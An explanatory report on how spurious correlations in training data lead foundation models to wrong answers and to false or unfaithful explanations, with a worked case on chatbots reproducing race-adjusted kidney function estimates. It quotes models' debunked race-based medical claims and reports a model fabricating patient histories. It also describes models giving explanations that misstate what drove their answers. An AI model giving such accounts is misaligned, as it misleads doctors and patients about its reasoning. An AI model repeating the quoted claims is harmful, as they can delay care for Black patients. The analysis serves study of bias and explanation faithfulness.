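# How biased training data leads foundation models to incorrect explanations

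## Spurious correlations and the two ways an explanation can be wrong

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train once on broad data and then use for many tasks. Today's chatbots run on foundation models, as do many programs that search or describe images. Most of the training data come from the web, where some things often appear together although neither is a reason for the other. A model can learn such a pattern, called a spurious correlation, and base an answer on it. If a user then asks why the model gave that answer, the explanation may also be wrong, either about the world or about how the model reached the answer.

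Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. Their examples included BERT and GPT-3, which process text, and CLIP, which matches pictures to captions. They chose the word "foundation" because other developers build on these models, and warned that every system built on one inherits its defects. A flaw learned from the training data can therefore appear in both a medical chatbot and a photo archive.

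### What the training rewards

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually by far the longest. For a language model, the data for this stage, called the pretraining corpus, is text such as news articles, reference pages, forum posts and computer code. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next word at each point. The model receives the opening words of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss.

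The loss formula does not distinguish patterns that explain an outcome from patterns that only help predict it. Anything that raises p lowers the loss, whether it is grammar, knowledge of animals or an accident of what people like to write about. Much of what raises p is co-occurrence, the appearance of two words or objects in the same document, sentence or image.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that training a model to predict text affects everything it later does. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, messages in a simple cipher to decode. It got 51% right when the correct answer was a probable English sentence but only 13% when the answer was an improbable string of words, even though the cipher works the same way in both cases. GPT-4 also counted a list of 29 letters as 30, a number that appears far more often in text. The study tested old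 models with plain prompts, and its analysis leaves out post-training, the later stage that uses examples, feedback or rewards to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. GPT-4 had been through post-training, though, and still favored probable answers.

A vision-language model learns from images and text together. CLIP, for example, is trained contrastively on batches of captioned pictures, which raises the model's score for each true pair and lowers its score for mismatched ones. Suppose one picture in a batch shows a cow in a field, and the others show a car, a bowl of soup and a wedding. The model can match the first picture to the caption containing "cow" using only the green grass. It could also use the animal, but that would improve its scores little. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) recounts that this kind of pretraining yields strong classifiers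 with no further training. To classify an image, a user writes "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel", and the model picks the caption with the higher score. If the model relied on grass in pretraining, it may well rely on grass here too.

### Cows, camels and the worst group

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the field's standard example, an imagined set of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on these photographs fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach. The following counts are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

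| Invented training set | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 |
| Camels | 25 | 475 |

A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right (95%), but it gets all 25 cows on sand and all 25 camels on grass wrong. A rule that uses the animal's shape is right 94% of the time in every group, because some pictures are blurred. Anyone would prefer the shape rule, but training that minimises the average error favours the background rule because it is one percentage point more accurate overall.

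The result is the same when the model predicts probabilities. A model with no information assigns each animal a probability of 0.5, and its average log loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A model that sees only the background can assign 0.95 to the animal that usually appears there, which lowers the loss to 0.20.

In general, let x be the input, y its label (cow or camel) and a some attribute of the input (grass or sand). Each pair (y, a) is a group, so the table has four groups. The correlation is a high conditional probability in the training data, P(y = cow | a = grass) = 475/500 = 0.95. It is spurious if the attribute a is not a reason for the label y and P(y | a) changes when the data come from elsewhere. In a country where cows and camels are equally common and both spend half their time on each kind of ground, P(y = cow | a = grass) falls to 0.5, and the background rule is no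 more accurate than random guessing.

Published definitions of spurious correlation tend to emphasize either causal irrelevance or failure to hold in new data. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes the spurious attribute as "causally irrelevant" to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it is not expected to hold in the future as it did in the past, and they suggest finding such correlations by comparing datasets. For example, cows may stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another, while their shape stays the same. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls the attribute "non-predictive" of the label, which makes sense only for data from a different source, because the attribute predicts the label very well in the training set.

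A model can learn a wrong explanation even from accurate data. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, retells a well-known medical case in which the training records showed that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than other patients. They died less often because doctors, seeing that they were at higher risk, treated them faster and more closely. A model that learns "asthma means low risk" may predict well while doctors ignore it, but it becomes dangerous once they start sending asthmatics home because of its predictions.

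It would be comforting if a model used such cues only for lack of anything better. A small calculation by Arjovsky and colleagues shows otherwise. Let X₁ cause Y, and let Y cause X₂:

- X₁ is random noise with variance σ².
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ².
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The best least-squares prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, that is about 0.09 for the cause and 0.91 for the effect. X₂ gets more weight because it tracks Y with much less noise. But if something outside the system sets X₂ to a million, Y does not change and the prediction rises by roughly 900,000. Only the predictor that gives X₁ the weight 1 and X₂ the weight 0 remains valid under every such change, and it has a larger error on the training data.

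Networks also tend to learn the easier feature first. Ye and colleagues describe how training on average loss leads a model to rely on the spurious feature *a* when it is strongly correlated with the label *y* and simpler to learn. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds this into an artificial version of the cow problem. In its three main collections, 95%, 97% and 99% of the animals are on their usual background, and the background signal is 100 times as strong as the animal signal.

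Average accuracy conceals all this, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst. In the invented example it is 0% for the background rule and 94% for the shape rule. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured both figures for standard models on three datasets:

| Task | Spurious attribute | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
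|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Water or land behind the bird | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Negation words such as "never" | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The models correctly labeled at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. They could correctly label the waterbirds on land in their training set, which made up only 56 of its 4,795 pictures, and still fail on new ones. These figures cover only predictions, because nobody asked the models to explain their answers.

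The problem predates foundation models and has several names, including shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was relying on signals unrelated to the sums. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists two famous later examples: an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

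*SPELUNKA* (2026) describes vision-language models as still prone to spurious correlations. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) argues that language models' confident false statements are another form of the same failure. Here the label is the answer the model writes, and the attribute is some feature of the question that often appeared with that answer in the training corpus.

### Missing cases, skewed proportions, false statements

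"Biased data" can mean at least three different defects in a corpus, and they call for different repairs.

Some combinations may be missing from the training data altogether. Without the 25 cows on sand and the 25 camels on grass, every cow would be on grass and every camel on sand, so the pictures could not show whether the label depends on the animal or the background. *Invariance Pair Guidance* calls this a perfect spurious correlation.

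The training data may also contain these cases, but in skewed proportions, as in the table with counts of 475 and 25. There, 50 pictures contradict the background rule and 950 fit it, so training still favors the rule.

A corpus can also contain false statements. Suppose a web page claims that cows cannot walk on sand. Changing the mix of photographs in the corpus would not make the claim true, and a model that repeats it has learned the text correctly. A real example is the race-adjusted estimates of kidney function that remain in older medical pages.

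Developers use "curation" to mean any deliberate choosing, removing, reweighting or rewriting of training data. Filtering removes items that someone judges poor or harmful, which can include pages with false claims. Balancing evens out how often an attribute occurs, alone or together with a label. This can correct a skew in the data, though some researchers argue against balancing. If the corpus has no picture of a camel on grass, neither method supplies one, so someone has to find or make one.

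### What counts as an explanation

People who want to know why a model gave an answer mostly look at a self-explanation, a chain of thought, or an attribution map. A self-explanation is a reason the model gives in words for its own answer, before or after giving it. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. An attribution map comes from a separate method that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. For an image, the map looks like a heatmap laid over the picture. In a text example from Camburu, a model gives the sentence "The movie was very good" four stars, and the explanation attributes three of them to "good" and one to "very".

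When a model explains its answer in words, it matters whether the answer or the reasoning comes first. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a puzzle in which a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together and the pen costs $2 less than the pencil, so the pen costs $0.25. When they asked for the answer before the reasoning, GPT-4 answered $1.25, wrote out correct algebra showing that the pencil costs $2.25, and then subtracted 2 from 2.25 and got 1.25. When they asked for the reasoning first, it answered $0.25. They attribute this to the fact that language models produce text one word at a time and can't go back, so a wrong answer becomes part of the input for the text that follows. This is a single example from 2023, but it shows how a model can produce an explanation that fits the answer it has already given.

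### True of the world, true of the model

In this report, an explanation is false if its facts are wrong or don't support the answer, and unfaithful if the model's answer didn't depend on what the explanation cites. An incorrect explanation is false, unfaithful, or both. Camburu calls the opposites of these two faults correctness and faithfulness, and warns against confusing the two properties.

Take a photograph of a cow on grass. The model answers "cow", which is right, and a user asks why.

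| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| True of the model | The model used the animal's shape. It explains: "It has horns and no hump." | The model used the grass. It explains: "An animal on grass is a cow." |
| Untrue of the model | The model used the grass. It explains: "It has horns and no hump." | The model used the grass. It explains: "It has four legs, and only cows have four legs." |

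The answer is correct in all four cells, so a test that scores only answers cannot distinguish them. *MVI-Bench* (2025) criticizes existing tests of visual question answering for checking whether the answer is correct but not whether it is based on the picture.

In the upper right cell, the explanation's observations are all correct, since the animal is standing on grass, but the claim that standing on grass makes an animal a cow is false. A model could instead report, "I went by the grass, which is a poor guide." That explanation would pass both tests even though the answer rests on a spurious correlation, so a badly founded answer can come with a correct explanation.

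A person who knows about cows can check whether an explanation is true of cows, but checking whether it correctly describes how the model reached its answer takes an experiment. For example, a researcher can paste the same cow onto sand and run the model again. If the answer changes to "camel", the horns were not enough to produce the answer "cow", even if the explanation cited only the horns. Attribution maps can mostly be checked only by experiment, since a heatmap over the grass doesn't describe cows.

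Even then there may be more than one faithful explanation. Camburu shows this with a toy program that scores film reviews. It checks a review for "very good", "nice" and "good", in that order, and returns 0.9, 0.7 or 0.6 for the first one it finds, or 0 if it finds none. A review containing both "good" and "nice" scores 0.7. One standard method finds the smallest set of words that would produce the score on their own, and picks out "nice". Another, which uses Shapley values from game theory, averages what each word adds over all combinations of the others. It assigns 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good", because "good" would have raised the score had "nice" been absent. Both describe the program accurately, so a mismatch between an explanation and one attribution method does not prove the explanation unfaithful. An explanation is much more clearly unfaithful if it leaves out what decided the answer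 and cites something that made no difference.

### From skewed data to an incorrect explanation

Skewed data can lead to an incorrect explanation by two routes, and both begin with a model that relies on the correlation.

An explanation can be wrong because the model states a spurious correlation as a reason. "It is a cow because it is on grass" accurately describes how the model reached its answer, but it is wrong about what makes an animal a cow. In the asthma case, the explanation would be "This patient is at low risk because she has asthma." A doctor would find that alarming, which makes the explanation useful because someone with some knowledge of the subject can see the model's defect.

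An explanation can also be wrong because the model uses the correlation but cites something else. It answers "cow" because of the grass but explains that the animal has horns. It rates the asthmatic patient as low risk because of her asthma but explains that she is young and her breathing is steady. Every word of the explanation may be true, so the doctor has no reason to object. Such explanations could come from the model's web training data, which contains many descriptions by people who did look at the animal or examine the patient. The model can produce similar text regardless of what determined its own answer. Camburu points out that unfaithful explanations can lead people to trust a dangerous model or distrust a sound one.

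From an explanation's text alone, it can be hard to tell whether a model decides badly and reports it accurately, gives an account that has little to do with how it decides, or both. Camburu built a method for provoking a model into contradicting itself, such as by mentioning a dog in a picture in one explanation and denying in another that the same picture has a dog in it. A good model of the time, trained on a large collection of human-written explanations, produced a significant number of these contradictions. Each one proves that something is wrong, but doesn't establish whether the fault is in the decision, the account of it, or both.

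## Race-based medicine in model answers: a worked case

For about two decades, the standard equations for kidney function estimated better function for Black patients than for other patients with the same blood test result. Medical societies dropped this adjustment in 2021, but language models still produced answers recommending it, sometimes with a biological explanation. The adjustment's history is documented, so we can compare the models' answers with older medical literature.

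### The equation and its multiplier

The glomerular filtration rate is the amount of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Doctors can't easily measure it, so they estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. The estimate, called the eGFR, is in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size. A high creatinine level suggests that the kidneys are clearing waste slowly, so it gives a low eGFR.

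*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* traces the racial adjustment to 1999, when the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study published the first widely used eGFR equation. Race was one of its six variables. The stated justification was that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". More muscle produces more creatinine, so on this reasoning a Black patient's kidneys must be healthier than the creatinine level suggests. The paper calls the claim about muscle a misconception without evidence behind it. Researchers simplified the equation in 2000 and revised its weights in 2006. In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a more accurate successor, which still included race. It has this form:

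eGFR = μ × min(Scr/σ, 1)^β₁ × max(Scr/σ, 1)^β₂ × γ^age × δ [if female] × ε [if Black]

Scr is the creatinine level, and σ is a reference level of 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The "min" term matters only for patients below the reference level and the "max" term only for those above it. The other Greek letters are constants, and ε is 1.159.

Suppose the equation gives 55 before the race multiplier. A patient recorded as white then has an eGFR of 55, while a patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level recorded as Black has an eGFR of 55 × 1.159, or about 64. Doctors generally diagnose chronic kidney disease when the eGFR stays below 60 for three months, so if these results persist, only the first patient meets that criterion. The multiplier raises any estimate between 51.8 and 60 above the threshold.

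In 2021 a working group led by the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new CKD-EPI equation without race. According to *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction*, the objections were that the race coefficient had no biological basis and could perpetuate disparities in care. In *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, Mensah (2026) adds that race is a sociocultural construct and that the coefficient artificially raised the results of people of African descent.

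*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* examines the effect of the change among adults in Amsterdam. Under the 2009 equation, Ghanaian participants had an average eGFR 3.2 points above that of participants of non-African descent. Without the race coefficient, their average was about 10 points below. The old and new equations still gave the same chronic kidney disease classification for at least 98.9% of participants in every group, because most people are far from the threshold.

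The 2009 equation therefore used race as a predictor, and the literature explained this with a claim about muscle. A language model trained on that literature could learn both the adjustment and the explanation.

### What chatbots answered in 2023

Two years after the change, *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester et al., 2023) tested whether chatbots still gave the old advice. The team questioned ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Bard from Google and Claude from Anthropic between May and August 2023. Four physicians wrote nine questions based on discredited formulas and on false beliefs that an earlier study had found among medical trainees. The team asked each model every question five times and cleared the conversation after each run, which gave 45 answers per model. Two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

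All four models produced such claims, though often in only some of the five runs.

| Topic of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Genetic basis of race | Almost all appropriate, though Claude also suggested a biological basis |
| Kidney function | Race-based content from every model |
| Lung capacity of a Black man or woman | Race-based content from every model |
| Lung capacity, with no race mentioned | No race-based content |
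| Skin thickness | Every model described racial differences that don't exist |
| Pain threshold | GPT-4 correct in all runs, Bard and Claude not |
| Brain size | Every model correctly denied a racial difference |

The repeated runs matter because a chatbot's output is partly random. If a model gives a race-based answer 20% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time. Five runs will catch it at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so a model that passes all five may still sometimes give a race-based answer.

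In some runs, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 justified the kidney adjustment by asserting that Black people have different muscle mass and therefore higher creatinine, which is essentially the justification from 1999. Claude explained a supposed difference in pain threshold by writing that "studies show" higher levels of a particular pain receptor in Black people. Bard reported no difference in pain threshold but claimed that some Black patients report less pain because they see it as weakness. Omiye and colleagues classed these claims as false or unsubstantiated. A kidney specialist would probably recognise the argument about muscle as outdated, but a patient would find it plausible.

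*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* tested Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language models, on the same nine questions. Med-PaLM 2 correctly rejected the premises of the questions about genetics, lung capacity and brain size. Reviewers still found some of the behaviours that Omiye and colleagues had reported, but no more than three of the five raters flagged any single answer for bias. If trained raters disagree about such answers, ordinary users can't be expected to catch every false explanation.

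### How much race changed the estimates

Omiye and colleagues studied what chatbots wrote about race. In April 2026, Han, Kim and colleagues reported in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* how much race changed the numbers that models gave. They simulated 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes and creatinine levels, and described each as either white or Black. In one prompt, for example, they described a 58-year-old white woman with a creatinine level of 0.8 and asked for only her eGFR, to two decimal places.

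The researchers then fitted the CKD-EPI formula to the answers. Taking logarithms turns its multiplications into additions:

log eGFR = log μ + β₁ log min(Scr/σ, 1) + β₂ log max(Scr/σ, 1) + age × log γ + female × log δ + Black × log ε

"Female" and "Black" are 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. An ordinary linear regression can estimate every term, and the fitted ε is the factor by which the model raised its estimates for Black patients. A simple formula fitted to a complicated model's answers is called a surrogate model.

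| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | 95% confidence interval | An estimate of 55 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 CKD-EPI equation | 1.159 | 1.144–1.170 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 1.149–1.158 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 1.224–1.230 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 1.005–1.010 | 55.4 |

The study is recent, but the models it tested date from 2023 and 2024. Their developers have since released several generations of successors, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. They do show that the adjustment affected the estimates even when nobody asked about race. Han and colleagues warn that overestimating a Black patient's kidney function can hide how severe the disease is and delay treatment.

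GPT-4's multiplier is very close to the published one, but the model was not simply calculating the 2009 CKD-EPI equation. Its estimates for the simulated patients averaged 111.7, whereas the equation gives 97.4, and they clustered around certain values instead of varying smoothly with the inputs. If GPT-4 had explained an estimate by citing the equation, the explanation would have been at least partly unfaithful. But the prompt asked only for a number, so there were no explanations to check.

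The claim about muscle mass is false, but it's harder to say whether it is also unfaithful. The prompts contained the patient's race but no information about muscle. Researchers could add each patient's muscle mass to the prompts and rerun the regression. If the estimates depended on assumed muscle mass, the race multiplier should shrink towards 1. Neither team ran this test.

According to one GPT-4 answer that Omiye and colleagues collected, normal lung function values are 10–15% lower for Black men and women than for white people of the same age and size. Forced vital capacity, the air a person can blow out after a full breath, is usually 4 to 5 litres in a healthy man, so a 10–15% reduction would be at least 0.4 litres. But when Han and colleagues asked GPT-4 to estimate forced vital capacity, its estimates were only 0.013 litres lower for Black men and 0.162 litres lower for Black women.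 The answer and the estimates come from separate experiments with different prompts, so the mismatch is only a hint that GPT-4's general claims about race misdescribed its own estimates.

### Do false beliefs go with biased ratings?

A model might repeat false claims about race without treating patients differently by race. In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) looked for a connection between the two. They built on a 2016 experiment in which 222 medical trainees rated the pain of one Black and one white patient from 0 to 10, then judged 15 statements about race and biology, 11 of them false. In March 2024, Deb and Rodman gave GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro the same tasks, along with each trainee's age, sex and training year.

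Gemini Pro rated 24% of the false statements as at least possibly true, compared with 9% for GPT-4 and 12% for the trainees. Pain ratings did not differ significantly between Black and white patients overall. But in a regression that pooled the trainees and models, Black patients were less likely to receive a rating above 7 when the rater accepted more false statements (the odds ratio for this interaction was 0.09, where 1 would mean no connection).

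This is some evidence that false beliefs go with biased ratings, but weak evidence about language models. The confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.64, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The trainees may also account for much of the effect. Deb and Rodman found no significant difference between the models and the trainees in how false beliefs related to pain ratings, but for GPT-4 the interval on that comparison runs from 0.00 to 1,312.63, which is too wide to rule out even a very large difference. The correlation also can't show that a false belief caused a model to give a lower rating, since both could come from the same text in the training corpus.

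### Pain management in newer models

The most extensive recent audit found little sign of racial bias in pain ratings. In November 2026, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews) tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each configuration was one model with a particular setting, such as step-by-step reasoning on or off. The models rated pain and chose painkillers for six emergency cases, and most configurations also handled 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight identities (four races and two sexes), with everything else unchanged. Some prompts stated the patient's race, and others suggested it only through a name.

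None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings on the clinician-written cases differed by at most 0.17 points on the 10-point scale. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer only slightly more often than asking the same question again. An auditor who ignored this variation between repeated answers could easily mistake it for bias.

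The result for opioids is less certain. An earlier part of the study, with four smaller models, could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. In the larger part, 9 of the 238 comparisons of opioid offers on the clinician-written cases could not exclude a difference of more than 10 points. Six comparisons were significant under a less strict correction applied within each configuration, and all six favored Black patients. For example, DeepSeek with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men. The models differed far more from one another, giving the white male patient the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model.

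Every prompt also asked for a one-sentence reason. Young and Matthews stored these sentences but did not analyse them, so their null result covers only ratings and treatment choices. A model could recommend the same drug for two patients and still justify it with a false claim about pain receptors. Because the researchers published the responses, others could look for such claims.

### Childhood obesity and other audits

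A different kind of question produced strong racial patterns. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which of two ten-year-olds was at higher risk of obesity. The children differed in one respect, such as race or household income, and the prompt stated that all other conditions were equal. The questions covered six areas, including diet, sleep and genetics. In one version, both children had the same risk factor, such as sleeping too little.

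In that version, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking chose the Black child over the white child in all six areas. GLM-4.7 did so in five, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Grok-4.1 and Qwen-3.5 Plus did so in four. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, judged the risk equal every time.

These answers are harder to assess than the kidney adjustment. In the United States, obesity is more common among Black children than white children, so race helps predict it. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences largely to social conditions, which were equal in the prompt. Choosing the Black child therefore means judging an individual by a population statistic. ChatGPT's answer is also ambiguous, because post-training may have taught the model to avoid racial comparisons regardless of the evidence.

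Knowing the models' reasons would help here. "Black families more often live far from affordable fresh food" and "Black children are genetically prone to obesity" support the same choice, but the first describes a social cause and the second treats race as biological. Wang and colleagues saved the full answers, but for these comparisons they coded only which child, if either, each model chose. They also checked the wording of 126 answers to separate questions that didn't mention race, and found no stigmatizing language. Inoffensive wording is a poor test for biased choices, because the same models chose the Black child in most direct comparisons.

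Other evidence is mixed. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports no significant racial differences in diagnostic accuracy for GPT-5 when it worked from text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few small differences, about as many as chance would produce in 108 comparisons without a correction for multiple testing. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tended to predict higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients. A review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, notes that GPT-3.5 also fabricated patient histories in that study. An invented history is especially misleading because it can make a biased prediction look like a conclusion from the patient's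 record. The same review lists other studies that found little or no racial bias, including one of GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy.

The newer audits thus provide much more evidence about decisions than about explanations. Researchers have compared stated reasons with hidden influences more directly in experiments on hiring decisions.

### Did the error come from the training data?

The medical literature is the most likely source of the kidney error. Equations with a racial adjustment were standard from 1999 to 2021, and papers and textbooks from those years are still in circulation. Newer papers still use the old equation, often for good reasons. *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction* mainly used the 2009 version because its patient data came from 2009 to 2018, when doctors used it. The Amsterdam study had to apply the old equation to compare it with the new one. A model trained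 to predict such text lowers its loss by learning the multiplier, whether or not the adjustment is medically sound.

The details of the answers fit this account. The chatbots' claim about muscle mass matches the published justification, and GPT-4's multiplier of 1.153 falls within the published multiplier's confidence interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's multiplier of 1.227 fits less well, because copying the 2009 equation would not produce it.

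None of these studies traced an answer to a training document. Omiye and colleagues point out that developers don't disclose how they train their models, which makes it impossible to know why a model fails on one question and succeeds on another. They suggest that post-training may have helped correct some answers on sensitive topics, such as race and genetics, where online misinformation is well known. Bard could also search the internet, so some of its errors may have come from pages it retrieved. Han and colleagues write that such problems ultimately stem from training data, but they examined only prompts and answers.

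Wang and colleagues say their account of the training data is an inference. When questioned in English, the three models from Chinese developers showed much the same racial pattern as most of the Western models. They may have learned the pattern from English-language medical papers, or their developers may have introduced it in post-training by using Western safety tests. Wang and colleagues propose asking the same questions in Chinese to help separate these explanations.

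Gemini 1.5 Pro's result is the hardest to explain by the corpus alone. Its training data very probably included papers with the old equation, yet it raised its estimates for Black patients by less than 1%. Google may have used more recent medical text or removed older pages, or post-training may have corrected the error. The model may also have learned both equations and favored the new one. A multiplier of 1.008 is consistent with all of these explanations, and only experiments that change the corpus and retrain the model can isolate the effect of the data.

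## Four views on where the fault lies

A developer who wants a chatbot to stop inflating estimates of kidney function for Black patients could remove the outdated papers from the pretraining corpus. She could also add more varied text, so that the model sees enough exceptions to the old pattern. If she thinks cleaning can never rid ordinary text of misleading patterns, she could instead change how she trains and tests the model. Even if one of these works, the chatbot may still justify its estimates with reasons it didn't use. These three options and the remaining problem correspond to four views of what causes incorrect explanations.

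### The corpus is at fault, so curate it

The case for curation starts from how companies use foundation models. A company that wants a medical chatbot usually adapts an existing model instead of training a new one, often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Bommasani and colleagues expect the foundation model to determine most of such a product's behavior, and so to cause much of the harm to users. They distinguish a model's intrinsic biases from the extrinsic harms that appear in a particular product. For example, a learned link between race and kidney function is an intrinsic bias, and a Black patient getting treatment too late because of that link is an extrinsic harm.

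If a hundred products share one flawed model, the developer can repair the corpus once, instead of each company trying to offset the flaw. Besides the data, Bommasani and colleagues mention two other causes: training methods that amplify a skew in the data, and development teams with too few members from the groups that the errors affect. But they write that models learn spurious correlations largely because the pretraining and adaptation data contain them, and that larger models cannot simply fix this.

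Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, give this idea a name and a formula:

CI = g(D_up → f, D_down, A_down), where f = f(D_up, M, A_up)

CI stands for catastrophic inheritance. D_up is the pretraining corpus, M the model, A_up the pretraining method, and f the pretrained model. A company then adapts f with its own data D_down and method A_down, and g is the harm that follows. This is more of a sketch than a theory, since nobody knows the form of either function and much of the paper is a plan for finding out. It does show why the corpus matters so much on this view. D_up enters only through f, so a company that controls only D_down and A_down can offset a defect in the corpus but can't remove it.

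Chen and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may hide a defect without removing it. A hospital could fine-tune a model until it answers questions about kidneys correctly, and then find the same racial assumption in an answer about lungs.

Besides spurious correlations, their list of defects includes duplicated text, captions that don't match their pictures, test questions that leak into the training data, toxic content, and concepts so rare that models barely recognize them. In one of their examples, a student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it gave her lighter skin and blue eyes. They also say the bias in the race-based medical answers that Omiye and colleagues collected most likely came from the pretraining data.

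Curation is the natural remedy, though its supporters consider it difficult. Chen and colleagues call it direct but usually resource-intensive, and think it technically impossible to find every biased item in a corpus of this size. Filtering can also remove some of the variety that makes a model useful, and retraining is expensive and may introduce new problems. So they also suggest repairs that leave the corpus unchanged. A developer could attach a small extra module to the model, train it further on unbiased synthetic examples, or use "unlearning" methods that try to remove something it has learned.

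Bommasani and colleagues concede that the relationship between a corpus and the biases a model acquires from it remains unclear. They propose looking for scaling laws for bias, formulas that researchers would fit to small models and use to predict how biased a large one will be. Without some formula like this, a curator can't know how much of a skew to remove to stop the model from relying on it.

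### Varied data contain counterexamples

A large corpus contains exceptions as well as skews. In the invented set of cows and camels, 25 of the 500 cows stood on sand. A million cows with the same skew would include 50,000 on sand. The background would still predict the animal 95% of the time, but the model would have many more chances to learn what to do when the background is misleading.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) provide the best experimental support for this idea in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They used MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. When the second sentence reuses the words of the first, it usually does follow. For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" implies "The doctor mentioned the manager."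 A separate test set called HANS contains pairs that break this pattern. "The manager saw the tourists" doesn't follow from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists", even though all its words appear in that sentence.

Without pretraining, the language model BERT scored 49.9% on HANS, no better than guessing. The pretrained version scored 62.5%. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1% in its larger version. These results might suggest that the grammar these models learned in pretraining was enough to keep them from relying on the pattern.

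Tu and colleagues found that the models were learning from exceptions in the fine-tuning data. MNLI contains 727 pairs like those in HANS, fewer than 0.2% of the total. The researchers took the pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first and removed more and more of them, starting with those whose sentences shared the most words. Accuracy on HANS fell nearly to chance for most of the pretrained models. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause such a drop. So pretraining had made the models much better at learning from a few counterexamples, but they still needed some.

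The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the pattern. Tu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs of questions from Quora, where a model must decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. Two questions made of the same words usually do, and the training data contains only 247 exceptions. On a test set of such exceptions, the pretrained models scored between 36% and 43%, while BERT without pretraining scored 41%. Tu and colleagues think these exceptions are harder to learn because the sentences are longer and the differences subtler. In one pair, the first question asks what is classy if you're poor but trashy if you're rich, and the second swaps "poor" and "rich".

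Those counterexamples were in the data for fine-tuning. For pretraining data, the main evidence comes from images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) asked why CLIP performs so well on photographs from new sources. Most models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a new test set collected in nearly the same way, while CLIP loses about 6. But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. It was trained on 400 million images from varied sources, with captions instead of labels and a contrastive training method, and it used text prompts at test time.

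To separate these causes, Fang and colleagues used a measure called effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on the old test)

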